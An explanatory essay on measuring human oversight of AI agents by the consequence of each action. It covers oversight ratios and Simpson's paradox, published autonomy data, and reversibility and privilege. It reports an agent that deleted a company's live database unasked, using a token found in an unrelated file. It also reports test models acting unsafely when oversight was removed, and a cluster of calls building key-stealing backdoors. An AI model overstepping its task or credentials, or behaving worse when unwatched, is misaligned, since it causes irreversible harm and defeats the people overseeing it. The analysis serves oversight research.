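# Weighting human oversight of AI agents by the consequence of each action

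## Why an average rate of human review can mislead

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as opening files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages. Each of these steps is an *agent action*, or tool call, and researchers who study agents often count these. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on individual tool calls in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), partly because it has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions.

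*Human review* of an action means that a person sees that specific action and can stop it before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who check only an agent's finished output will miss errors, some of them costly or irreversible, so someone has to judge the agent's conduct while it is running. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. They also observe that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in one of the calls that carry it out.

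For short tasks, a person can review everything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Longer chains of actions are another matter, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for people to approve each action in them. So an organisation reviews some actions and lets the rest through, and sooner or later somebody asks how many. The simplest answer is the *oversight ratio*:

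oversight ratio = actions that received human review ÷ all actions

An average rate of human review counts every action equally. The result depends on what counts as an action, since a single tool call can do very little or a great deal. The tool catalogue in *AnyAct* (2026), for example, includes one tool that looks up a zoom level and another that summarises revenue by promotion. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of records of agents developing scientific ideas, each agent message that used tools contained 3.27 calls on average, so counting those messages instead of calls would make the denominator less than a third as large.

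### The same actions, reviewed differently

Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions in week A. Of these, 9,000 are reads, such as opening a file or looking up a record. Another 920 are easily reversed writes, such as edits to a document with version history. The remaining 80 are *high-consequence actions*: payments, deletions of live databases, and messages to every customer. Each group is a *consequence class*, a set of actions whose possible harms are similar enough to count together. The counts are hypothetical, but the proportions are plausible. In *IdeaTrail*, reading and retrieval made up 87.7% of calls, and writing and editing 9.5%.

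*Coverage* is the share of actions in one class that humans reviewed. In week B the agent does the same work, but the company has told its reviewers to check different actions.

| Class | Actions | Reviewed, week A | Coverage, week A | Reviewed, week B | Coverage, week B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 9,000 | 7,200 | 80% | 900 | 10% |
| Reversible writes | 920 | 644 | 70% | 460 | 50% |
| High-consequence actions | 80 | 20 | 25% | 80 | 100% |
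| All actions | 10,000 | 7,864 | 78.6% | 1,440 | 14.4% |

The bottom row gives the oversight ratio. In week A, a person saw one in four of the payments and deletions, and 60 high-consequence actions went ahead without review. A manager who knew only the 78.6% for that week would probably guess that the share was about four in five.

The arithmetic behind this is short. The oversight ratio is an average of the class coverages, in which each coverage counts in proportion to the class's share of all actions:

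78.6% ≈ (90% × 80%) + (9.2% × 70%) + (0.8% × 25%)

The last term, the contribution of the high-consequence actions, is 0.2 percentage points. The ratio would have been 78.4% if the reviewers had ignored all 80 of these actions, and 79.2% if they had looked at every one. Going from no oversight of the most dangerous class to complete oversight would therefore raise the ratio by only 0.8 percentage points, a change that anyone tracking it from week to week would take for noise.

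In week B the ratio drops by 64 points while coverage of the top class goes from 25% to 100%. On a chart of the oversight ratio this looks like a collapse. Most people responsible for the agent would nevertheless prefer week B, provided that the company has sorted its actions sensibly. (That proviso carries some weight. Reviewers in week B skipped 8,100 reads, and if some of those exposed medical records to an outsider, they belonged in a different class.)

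A reader also cannot calculate the share of high-consequence actions that humans reviewed from the oversight ratio alone. If 80 of 10,000 actions are high-consequence, any ratio from 0.8% to 99.2% is consistent with humans having reviewed none of those 80, all of them, or any number in between.

### A different mix of actions

Weeks A and B are easier to compare than most because they differ only in what the reviewers did. An agent's work can change too. In week C, the company moves its agent from research to updating old records, so most of its actions are now writes. The reviewers have also become more diligent with every type of action.

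| Class | Actions, week A | Coverage, week A | Actions, week C | Reviewed, week C | Coverage, week C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 9,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 1,700 | 85% |
| Reversible writes | 920 | 70% | 7,920 | 5,940 | 75% |
| High-consequence actions | 80 | 25% | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| All actions | 10,000 | 78.6% | 10,000 | 7,664 | 76.6% |

Coverage is five points higher in every class, and the oversight ratio is two points lower.

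The ratio fell two points because the agent did far more writes, which reviewers check less often than reads, even though they reviewed a larger share of both. With week C's coverage and week A's mix of actions, the ratio would have been 83.6%, five points higher than in week A. But 70 in every hundred actions moved from reads, where coverage is 85%, to writes, where it is 75%. That shift lowers the ratio by 70% of ten points, or seven points, to 76.6%.

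Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables disappears or reverses when one divides the population into groups. Here the variables are the week and whether an action received review, and the groups are the consequence classes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had noticed the effect by 1903, though it takes its name from a 1951 paper by Simpson. In early Covid-19 data, for example, the fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but within every age group it was higher in China.

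The reversal cannot happen if both weeks have the same mix of actions. It also cannot happen if the lowest class coverage in one week is above the highest in the other, because an average always lies between the smallest and largest of the values being averaged. Neither condition held for weeks A and C, because the mix changed and coverage of reads in week A (80%) was above coverage of writes in week C (75%).

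Complete reversals may be uncommon in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put their probability at no more than about 3%, but cautions that the value of this estimate depends on whether the assumptions about sampling are sensible. In the example above, where coverage rose five points everywhere, more than half of all actions had to move from reads to writes before the ratio fell. But a smaller shift still distorts the result. If 20% of actions had moved, the ratio would have risen by three points instead of five, and nobody would have noticed anything odd. People who compile such figures will probably meet this less obvious error most often.

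The mix of an agent's actions can change without anyone deciding to change its work. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared how coding agents approached the same 110 programming tasks. With the same surrounding software, GPT-5.4 used 24.4 actions per task on average and the later GPT-5.6 Sol used 12.8. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 31.3 actions to 54.4 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Changes to files fell from 19.9% of its operations to 15.4%, because the additional actions were largely exploring and reading.

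If a team reviewed every file change such an agent makes, and nothing else, its oversight ratio on those figures would fall from about 20% to about 15% when somebody turned up the effort setting. Yet the reviewers would be following the same rule and looking at more changes per task, roughly eight instead of six.

The mix of actions also differs by job. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost two million tool calls from open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. Dedicated reading tools accounted for 14.7% of the calls and editing tools for 14.0%, while shell commands of all kinds made up more than 45%. The research agents in *IdeaTrail* did far more reading and retrieval, at nearly 88%. The mix in *SWE-chat* also changed during a task, as agents tended to read and search first, then edit files and run builds. Two companies with identical review practices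 could therefore report quite different oversight ratios because one has its agents write software and the other has them read papers.

*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents a reversal in data on human involvement with agents, although the data concern the outcome of the work and not its review. The study covered 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository) from five coding agents. Project maintainers merged 53.8% of the requests that credited a co-author, which the researchers took as a sign of human involvement, and 79.8% of the rest. Human involvement therefore looked like a handicap, but one agent, Codex, had submitted 64.9% of all the requests, had a high merge rate and almost never credited a co-author. Within four of the five agents, co-authored requests were merged more often, by 41.2 percentage points for Copilot and 33.5 for Devin,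 though the other two of these four gaps were small enough to be chance.

When Yu and colleagues then compared requests within the same repository, Devin's gap shrank to 1.6 points. Copilot's fell to a statistically insignificant 4.8 points once they also excluded requests with only one commit (a saved set of changes). They recommend against merge rates that pool the agents, and the rest of their analysis suggests that separating the agents is not enough. Similarly, a table of coverage by consequence class removes the distortion from mixing classes, but it can still hide a difference between two teams or two agents within one class.

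### What the plain average is good for

The plain oversight ratio is still worth keeping despite these problems. It takes only two counts and a division, and two auditors with the same log and the same definitions of action and review should get the same result. A *weighted ratio*, in which each action counts in proportion to a weight for its consequence, also requires someone to decide how bad a deleted file is compared with a mistaken payment. Sensible people will differ on that judgement, and a company under pressure could choose weights that favour itself.

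The average rate is also useful for planning reviewers' work. If each review takes half a minute, the 7,864 reviews of week A need about 66 hours, and the 1,440 of week B need 12. A manager could not work this out from coverage of the top class alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points, but one needed 39.2% human review to reach a reliability target of 76%, while the other needed 29.6%. Whoever pays the reviewers might choose a system based on that difference. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, separately for each tier of risk, so the total is not enough even for planning workload.

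A sharp change in the ratio can show that people have changed how they supervise. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Any oversight ratio for those users would correctly fall, but it would not reflect that they also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

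A falling average rate of human review is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether people are reviewing fewer dangerous actions or only fewer trivial ones, or whether the agent has started doing different work. Anthropic, which publishes its own averages, warns that they "can obscure deployments at the frontier", meaning the riskiest and most autonomous uses.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether review works. The *detection rate* does, because it is the share of harmful actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. A person can click "approve" 7,864 times without reading anything, and Zhu and Cai point out that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds. Coverage by class doesn't measure detection either, but it limits how many harmful actions review can stop. If harmful actions are as common among the unreviewed payments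 and deletions in week A as among the reviewed ones, even a perfect reviewer would stop only a quarter of them. The reviewers in week B, who see all 80 payments and deletions, would stop a larger share if they caught more than one harmful action in four.

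## What published figures on agent actions and human review show

To calculate coverage for a consequence class, we need to know how much harm each action could do and whether a person reviewed it. Anthropic's February 2026 study has estimates close to both, from a very large sample of real agents' actions. It found that 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, which offers a check on the worked example, where 80 of 10,000 actions, also 0.8%, were high-consequence.

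### A million tool calls

The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own software. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude label each one from its context, which includes the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. They arrived at three main figures:

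- 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Neither the 80% nor the 73% is a rate of human review. The 80% depends on what safeguards an agent has. If an agent's permissions only let it read from one database, all of its calls count as safeguarded, whether or not anyone looks at them. The 73% is closer to a rate of review, but "in some way" is a broad criterion. Many transcripts contain text from people who aren't steering the agent, for example because the agent's job is to moderate their messages. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes identified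 a human where there was none. (In another footnote they say that it "often" overestimated human involvement.) They therefore advise readers to treat these estimates as an upper bound.

That bound is uncertain because a customer's software may hold an agent's email in a queue until an employee releases it, and Anthropic would see only the call that wrote the email. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe such review. So 73% probably overstates how often Claude could see a person involved, and it may understate how often someone had a chance to stop an action. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

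The 0.8% figure also requires care because it is a share of calls, not tasks. The researchers note that their sample overrepresents deployments that make many calls in a row, as coding agents do. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. Suppose a coding agent makes 50 calls per task, none irreversible, while a customer service agent makes five, the last of which sends the customer an email. If the two agents complete equal numbers of tasks, only about 1.8% of calls are irreversible, but half of all tasks end with an irreversible action.

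### What the totals leave open

Anthropic's post reports that about 8,000 calls were irreversible and about 270,000 had no apparent human involvement, but it doesn't report how many were both. Anyone responsible for an agent would want to know how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved, and these totals allow any number from none to all 8,000.

| If human involvement in irreversible calls was | Irreversible, human involved | Irreversible, no human | Reversible, human involved | Reversible, no human |
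|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 8,000 | 729,000 | 262,000 |
| 73%, the same as overall | 5,800 | 2,200 | 723,000 | 267,000 |
| 100% | 8,000 | 0 | 721,000 | 270,000 |

Every row of this table (with counts rounded) produces the same headline figures of 73% and 0.8%, so those figures can't show how many of the irreversible calls had human involvement. For reversible calls, the share with human involvement must lie between 72.8% and 73.6%.

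The same calculation works for anyone's figures. If people reviewed a share R of all actions, and a class makes up a share C of them, then

lowest possible coverage of the class = (R + C − 1) ÷ C, or 0% if that is negative

highest possible coverage of the class = R ÷ C, or 100% if that is larger

If a class makes up 0.8% of actions, people could review 99.6% of all actions and still miss half of that class.

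The middle row of the table may be about right, because a developer who adds an approval step will usually put it in front of emails and payments before file reads, which would push human involvement in irreversible calls above 73%. But Anthropic's examples of the highest autonomy include groups of calls in which agents automatically send meeting reminders or trade cryptocurrency. A meeting reminder is about as hard to take back as an email to a customer, so some irreversible calls probably went through with nobody watching, unless those agents were running in simulations, which Anthropic says is possible.

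Claude labeled calls for both reversibility and human involvement, so counting the irreversible calls that involved a human should not require new data. Claude tends to see human involvement where there is none, which would inflate the count. The count would also include test traffic, because the labels don't distinguish live use from evaluations, and several of the riskiest groups of calls look like security tests. Test systems often run with nobody approving their calls, so if many of the irreversible calls came from tests, the share with human involvement could be higher in live use than the raw count suggests.

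### Risk scores and cluster averages

Anthropic's researchers also had Claude score calls for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, while a high score means it is operating independently. The researchers relied on Claude's general judgement instead of writing criteria for each level, so that it could consider things they had not anticipated. They caution that the scores are more useful for comparing actions than as individual values.

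They then grouped similar calls into clusters and published the average scores of each. These are some of their examples:

| Cluster of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as normal features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
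| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency autonomously for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders automatically | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Autonomous cryptocurrency trading has a surprisingly low average risk score of 2.2, not far above meeting reminders. Perhaps Claude gave low scores because the sums were small or the trades were simulated. But the average could also hide some very dangerous calls. The scale starts at 1, so in a cluster that averages 2.2, up to 15% of the calls could score 9 if the rest scored 1. A cluster of price checks with an occasional transfer of someone's savings might have scores like these. Counting the calls that scored 8 or more would distinguish between these possibilities.

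Clustering can also miss rare dangers, because Anthropic's system automatically drops clusters with too few calls or customers. This protects privacy, but it means that a task performed by only a handful of companies will not appear, and an unusual and hazardous use of agents is likely to begin as such a task. Anthropic describes its headline numbers as "reassuring" in the same sentence as its warning about averages.

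### Complex tasks and long sessions

The post does break down human involvement by task complexity. For the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement. For highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws, the share was 67%. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

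Complexity is a poor stand-in for consequence, though. An agent can send $50,000 to the wrong account in a very simple task, or spend days writing a compiler without putting anyone at risk. The drop from 87% to 67% would be worrying if irreversible calls occurred mostly in complex tasks, but might not matter much if they occurred mostly in simple ones. Like the oversight ratio, the overall 73% depends on the mix of work, and would fall if customers gave their agents more complex tasks.

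Anthropic has more detailed data from Claude Code because it can follow whole sessions of its own product. Among the company's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop could mean that oversight declined or that people had less to correct. The number of interventions doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because stopping a bad deletion and correcting a variable name each count as one.

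Pauses by the agent are also hard to interpret. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and Anthropic considers such stops an important kind of oversight. Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped in 500,000 completed turns (a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping). The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation before taking an action. A company that counted every pause as human review would greatly overstate how often people approved specific actions.

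Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures supervision by time. It uses activity records from Claude Code to estimate the share of each turn during which a human was actively involved, and classes 30% or less as low supervision. Supervision was low in 9% of the shortest 90% of turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1%.

Some of the long turns were long because the agent was waiting, which makes this finding less alarming than it sounds. One agent ran for over three hours while an automated build-and-test process finished. If a person had spent ten minutes of that time approving every risky command, the turn would still have counted as low supervision, at under 6%. The records also don't show whether a person was interrupting the agent or giving it more information. The share of time has the same weakness as the share of actions as a measure of oversight, because it gives a minute of waiting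 the same weight as a minute in which the agent changes a live database.

### Counting tools instead of calls

Studies of the tools available to agents cover many more developers than Anthropic's data, but they are less direct evidence of what agents do. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers package MCP tools in servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools.

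Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's shorter account of the same research, gives the starting share as 24%. It may draw on an earlier version of the data, since several of its other figures stop in January 2026. The difference matters little because the starting share is based on a small number of downloads. There were about 80,000 in January 2025 and 14 million a year or so later.

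The 65% is based on downloads, so it doesn't measure the share of what agents do. A download shows that someone installed a server, but one installation may lead to a million calls or none. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers two tools for reading and eight for writing, every download adds two uses for reading and eight for writing, even if the agents that use it spend nearly all their time reading. The 65% therefore depends partly on how developers bundle their tools.

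The download figures also cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and they leave out cached copies and servers that run remotely. Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect developers trying out tools rather than companies using them routinely. On NPM, one of the two software registries that Stein used, 13 servers accounted for 79.3% of downloads, so one or two wrong labels among those could shift the overall trend.

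The 65% figure is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%. Most action tools do things that people can undo, such as editing files, and agents may call them much less often than they call tools for reading.

Stein tried to measure how consequential the tools were by matching each one to a work task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then to a job. O\*NET surveys workers on how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation or finances, and converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Stein classed a tool as high-stakes if the matching job scored above 75 and as low-stakes if it scored below 50. Most action tools supported medium-stakes jobs such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more tools for high-stakes jobs than expected from the general pattern.

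That general pattern is very weak. The curve Stein fitted to stakes and number of tools explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations. A bigger problem is that the score is for the whole job, and most jobs include both grave and trivial tasks. Stein notes that the tools for high-stakes occupations typically handle the less weighty tasks, so medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The score can therefore overstate the stakes of what a tool does. Understating them seems at least as serious an error. A systems administrator has a medium-stakes job by this measure, but a tool that does the same work may be able to delete a live database, which is one of the accidents Stein cites as a reason for studying agents' tools.

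The UK AI Security Institute counted 46 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later, with a notable concentration in cryptocurrency, where transactions can be irreversible. Stein's paper gives 47 for January 2025 and 1,578 for February 2026, a 34-fold increase. The number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers seem to have roughly kept pace with the rest. Agents have many more ways to spend money than before, but these counts don't show that developers turned towards payments in particular.

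The figures also can't show whether anyone approves the payments. Stein ranked the servers by how directly they can make payments, from those that only display invoices to those that send cryptocurrency themselves, but a company can add an approval step to any of them. Stein explains that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, not on which tools it has.

Tool names are also becoming less informative. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An agent with a browser can use the same clicking tool to read the news, buy a plane ticket or delete an account. Stein accepts that the method can't meaningfully classify what agents do with such tools, and suggests that future work measure the actions themselves and might distinguish them by reversibility and consequence.

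A later and larger count, Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), covers 696,291 tools, which researchers at the AI company collected from seven public directories in May 2026. Much of the difference from Stein's total probably comes from searching more places and filtering less strictly, and only three months separate the two counts. The Cohere team found that 2.6% of the tools can carry out a recognised work task from start to finish. The researchers say they counted what developers have made available, not what anyone has adopted, so their dataset doesn't measure how often agents act or how often people check them.

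### Reads and writes at one developer

Atlassian, which makes the workplace software Jira and Confluence, reports that agents make more than five million tool calls to its MCP server every working day. Nearly a third of these are writes, such as creating a work item or updating its status, which comes to roughly 1.6 million changes a day. The share of writes is much higher than the 9.5% for writing and editing among the research agents in *IdeaTrail*. The figures don't reflect only coding agents, since 44% of the people using the server don't work on software teams.

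An overall rate of human review would provide some information about a class this large. If writes were exactly a third of calls and people had reviewed 73% of all calls, they must have reviewed at least 19% of the writes. But most writes of this kind are easy to correct, such as a mistaken status update, which takes seconds to fix. Deleted project records may be impossible to recover, and if deletions are as rare as the irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample, the same overall rate is again possible even if people reviewed none of them.

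Atlassian presents its figures as good news about adoption, arguing that each write adds to an organisation's shared records. It mentions that administrators can control which AI clients connect and audit what those clients do. It does not say how many of the 1.6 million daily writes a person saw beforehand.

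## What makes one action more consequential than another

A status update and the deletion of a project's records both count as writes. To tell such actions apart in advance, an assessor has to consider four properties: reversibility (how easily people could undo the action), privilege (what the credentials behind it allow), blast radius (how much it could affect) and severity (how bad the effect would be). These often go together, but any of them can be high while the others are low.

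### Reversibility

*Reversibility* is how fully, how quickly and with how much effort and expense people can undo an action's effects. To judge it, an assessor asks who could put things right if the action turned out to be a mistake, how long that would take, and what would still be wrong afterwards.

Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications and databases, used to handle deletions differently depending on how they were made. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a customer who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that deleted the same volume through Railway's API erased it immediately. The customer and the data could be identical in both cases, and only the chance to undo the deletion differed.

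A delay like this helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, the 48 hours will have run out.

Assessors should also separate technical reversal from practical reversal. Technical reversal restores a system to its earlier state, for example by recovering a deleted file. Practical reversal undoes what the action did to people, which is often impossible. Suppose an agent wrongly emails a customer that her insurance has lapsed. The company can correct its database in a minute, but if she has already read the email and bought another policy, the correction doesn't get her money back.

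The software company Rubrik sells a tool that rolls back an agent's changes to files, databases and code. But one of its managers warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers, and actions outside a company's own systems, are harder to undo. Actions inside those systems can also become harder to undo with time. IT Brew gives the example of a cleaning company's agent that might overwrite a correct record of a finished job, which could affect what people are paid. Restoring the record solves the problem if it happens before payday, but after that someone may already have been paid the wrong amount.

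An irreversible action isn't necessarily a serious one. A bus ticket may be non-refundable, but buying the wrong one hardly matters. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible includes emails to customers, most of which probably do no harm, so it doesn't tell us what share of actions are high-consequence. (How much weight irreversibility should get against the other properties is a separate decision.)

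### Privilege

*Privilege* is what the credentials behind an action allow, regardless of what the task required. The assessor can consider the worst outcome these credentials would permit if the agent got this call wrong.

Suppose an agent adds a web address to a company's test site. Its token (a string of characters that works like a password for programs) might be valid only for the test site or for everything the company runs. If the request is correct, the result is the same with either token. But if the agent has filled in the wrong site, the request fails with the test-site token and may change the live site with the broader one.

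The privilege of an agent's credentials matters when a reviewer can read the exact command but doesn't know precisely what it will affect. Agents often refer to things by long identifiers, and a person can't tell from a string of letters and digits whether a storage volume holds test data or a company's only customer records. The credentials are then the best available guide to how bad a mistake could be. If the reviewer does know precisely what the command will affect, privilege shouldn't matter, because the command will do the same thing whichever token is behind it.

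Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access that Railway offers. An account token covers everything in a customer's account, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or one environment within it. OAuth lets an outside application act for a user with specific permissions the user has granted. By this description, the three tokens differ in where they work, and only OAuth also limits what an application may do there. A project token can therefore still be dangerous if the project contains a live database.

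### Blast radius and severity

*Blast radius* is how many records, people or systems, or how much money, one action can affect. An assessor can ask how far the effects of a mistake would spread before anyone could stop them. Emailing the wrong price to one customer and emailing it to all 50,000 customers differ only in blast radius, since the agent may use the same account for both and neither email can be undone once it has been read.

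*Severity* is how bad the direct effect is for each person or thing affected. A clinic's agent might message a patient the wrong appointment time or the wrong dose of a medicine. Both messages come from the same account, go to one person and are equally hard to recall, but the wrong dose could kill the patient. To judge severity, the assessor asks what would happen to one affected person if nobody corrected the error.

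Of the four properties, severity probably depends most on judgement. A company can count recipients, look up what a token permits and try restoring a backup, but it has to judge how much worse a missed appointment is than a late delivery.

### The six risk dimensions of AURA-Eval

Shang, Androna and colleagues divide risk more finely in *AURA-Eval* (September 2026), a test they designed to measure whether agents notice that a situation has become riskier and change their behaviour.

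| Dimension in AURA-Eval | What it measures | Lower-risk and higher-risk examples | Closest property above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | How harmful the action's direct output is | A scheduling error; leaked credentials | Severity |
| Scale | How many people or things the action touches directly | One recipient; all employees | Blast radius |
| Target susceptibility | How sensitive or defenceless the affected person or thing is | A tech-savvy adult; a child | Severity |
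| System dependency | How much other people or systems rely on the affected component | A personal draft; a company-wide email template | Blast radius |
| Oversight | How far someone can intercept or review the action before it takes effect | A mandatory confirmation; automatic execution | None |
| Reversibility | How far people can restore what the action affected | A deleted file that the system still keeps; confidential information made public | Reversibility |

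System dependency is a useful addition because a count of affected items would miss it. An agent that introduces an error into an email template changes one file, but the error may then appear in every message the company sends from that template. AURA-Eval puts the amount of a transfer under harm intensity, whereas the definition of blast radius above includes money. Either choice works, as long as an assessor doesn't count the same $50,000 twice. None of the six dimensions corresponds to privilege.

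Shang and colleagues began with 157 records of agents' work in which a risk had arisen without any attacker. They rewrote the scenarios to change one dimension at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and asked 20 AI models to produce the next step. A panel of three models judged whether each step was safe.

When the researchers removed oversight, 45 of the 86 cases in which an agent had originally acted safely (52.3%) became unsafe. When they varied scale instead, 14 of 78 (17.9%) became unsafe. In one scenario, models that had at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it once the user had authorised it in advance and become unavailable, although the data had not changed.

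These samples are small, and AI judges make mistakes. In a check on 84 samples, a panel of five models matched human safety labels 78.6% of the time. Some of the 45 changes may also reflect the scenario more than the agent. For example, requesting a deletion can be safe if a mandatory confirmation follows, but the same request is unsafe if the system carries it out immediately.

Oversight belongs in AURA-Eval because an agent should be more careful when nobody will catch its mistakes. But a measure of oversight would be circular if it also used oversight to decide how consequential an action is. Suppose the company in the worked example moved an action to a lower class whenever a person reviewed it. More review could then never raise the top class's coverage, because every reviewed action would leave that class. In week A, the 20 high-consequence actions that people reviewed would leave,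 and the remaining 60 would have a coverage of 0%. In week B, all 80 would leave, and there would be no coverage to calculate.

A company should class an action by the harm it could do if no person reviewed it, and only then take the reviews into account. When classing the action, it can still consider safeguards that work without a reviewer. A spending limit reduces the damage a payment can do, and a 48-hour delay makes a deletion easier to reverse if someone is likely to notice it within that time.

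### Why a read is not always harmless

Not every read belongs in the lowest-consequence class, even though opening a file changes nothing in it, because nobody can take information back from a person who has seen it. If an agent retrieves medical records and includes them in an answer to the wrong person, the disclosure is permanent. Claude's risk scores in Anthropic's study are consistent with this, averaging higher for retrieving patients' records than for deploying fixes to live web applications.

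An attack on Railway in October 2026 shows what an attacker can gain just by reading data. The attacker was an outsider, not a customer's AI agent. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that the attacker obtained and decrypted customers' variables in at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Variables are stored settings that often include database passwords and keys to other services.

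In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) advises Railway customers who also use databases from another company, Prisma. Anyone who has the connection string for such a database can read and change all of it. Creating a new string doesn't disable the old one, so the customer has to replace the credential completely. Datta also mentions developers who reported unexpected charges or usage on their AI accounts, but cautions that these are individual reports.

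Replacing a stolen password prevents further use of it, but doesn't recover what the thief already copied. Further use of stolen medical records can't be prevented this way, because a patient's medical history can't be replaced.

How reads are classified can greatly change coverage. Suppose that 40 of the 9,000 reads in the worked example could have exposed patients' records or passwords, and that reviewers checked these as often as other reads. Moving them to the top class would enlarge it from 80 actions to 120. Week B's coverage of the class would fall from 100% to 70%, because people reviewed all 80 of the original actions but only four of the 40 reads. Week A's would rise from 25% to 43%, so week B would still have higher coverage, but by 27 percentage points instead of 75.

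Reading data can also give an agent what it needs for a harmful action later in the same task. This happened at PocketOS, where the agent found a powerful token in a file.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* records the basic facts, but most of the detail comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautions that Crane relied heavily on the agent's explanation of what went wrong. Railway, which hosted the database, published an account that matches his on the main steps.

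The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, though no one had told it to delete anything. It found a token in an unrelated file and sent one call to Railway's API. Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he watched the incident happen in nine seconds from his computer. Even though he was watching, he had no realistic chance to review the deletion.

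Deleting a test volume should have affected only a few developers, but this volume held the live data of rental firms across the country. Reports differ on how a repair in staging could delete live data. Aquino writes that the volume had the same name in both environments, while Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the storage as tied to the live database. Landymore quotes the agent as saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

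The token also carried far more privilege than the task required. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, someone had created it solely to manage website domains, but it gave access to the whole account, including the power to delete volumes. Mondaq blames Railway for giving every token full permissions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, replies in effect that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make that choice obvious. A token that worked only in staging might have prevented the deletion, but one for the live project might not have, even if its owner had intended it only for domains.

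The agent used the API, which deleted data immediately, rather than the website, where a 48-hour delay allowed time to reverse a deletion. Crane said the backups were on the same volume as the data and disappeared with it. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion extended to the backups and made them look unavailable, but Railway kept separate "disaster backups" at another site. PocketOS therefore believed the loss was permanent when it was not.

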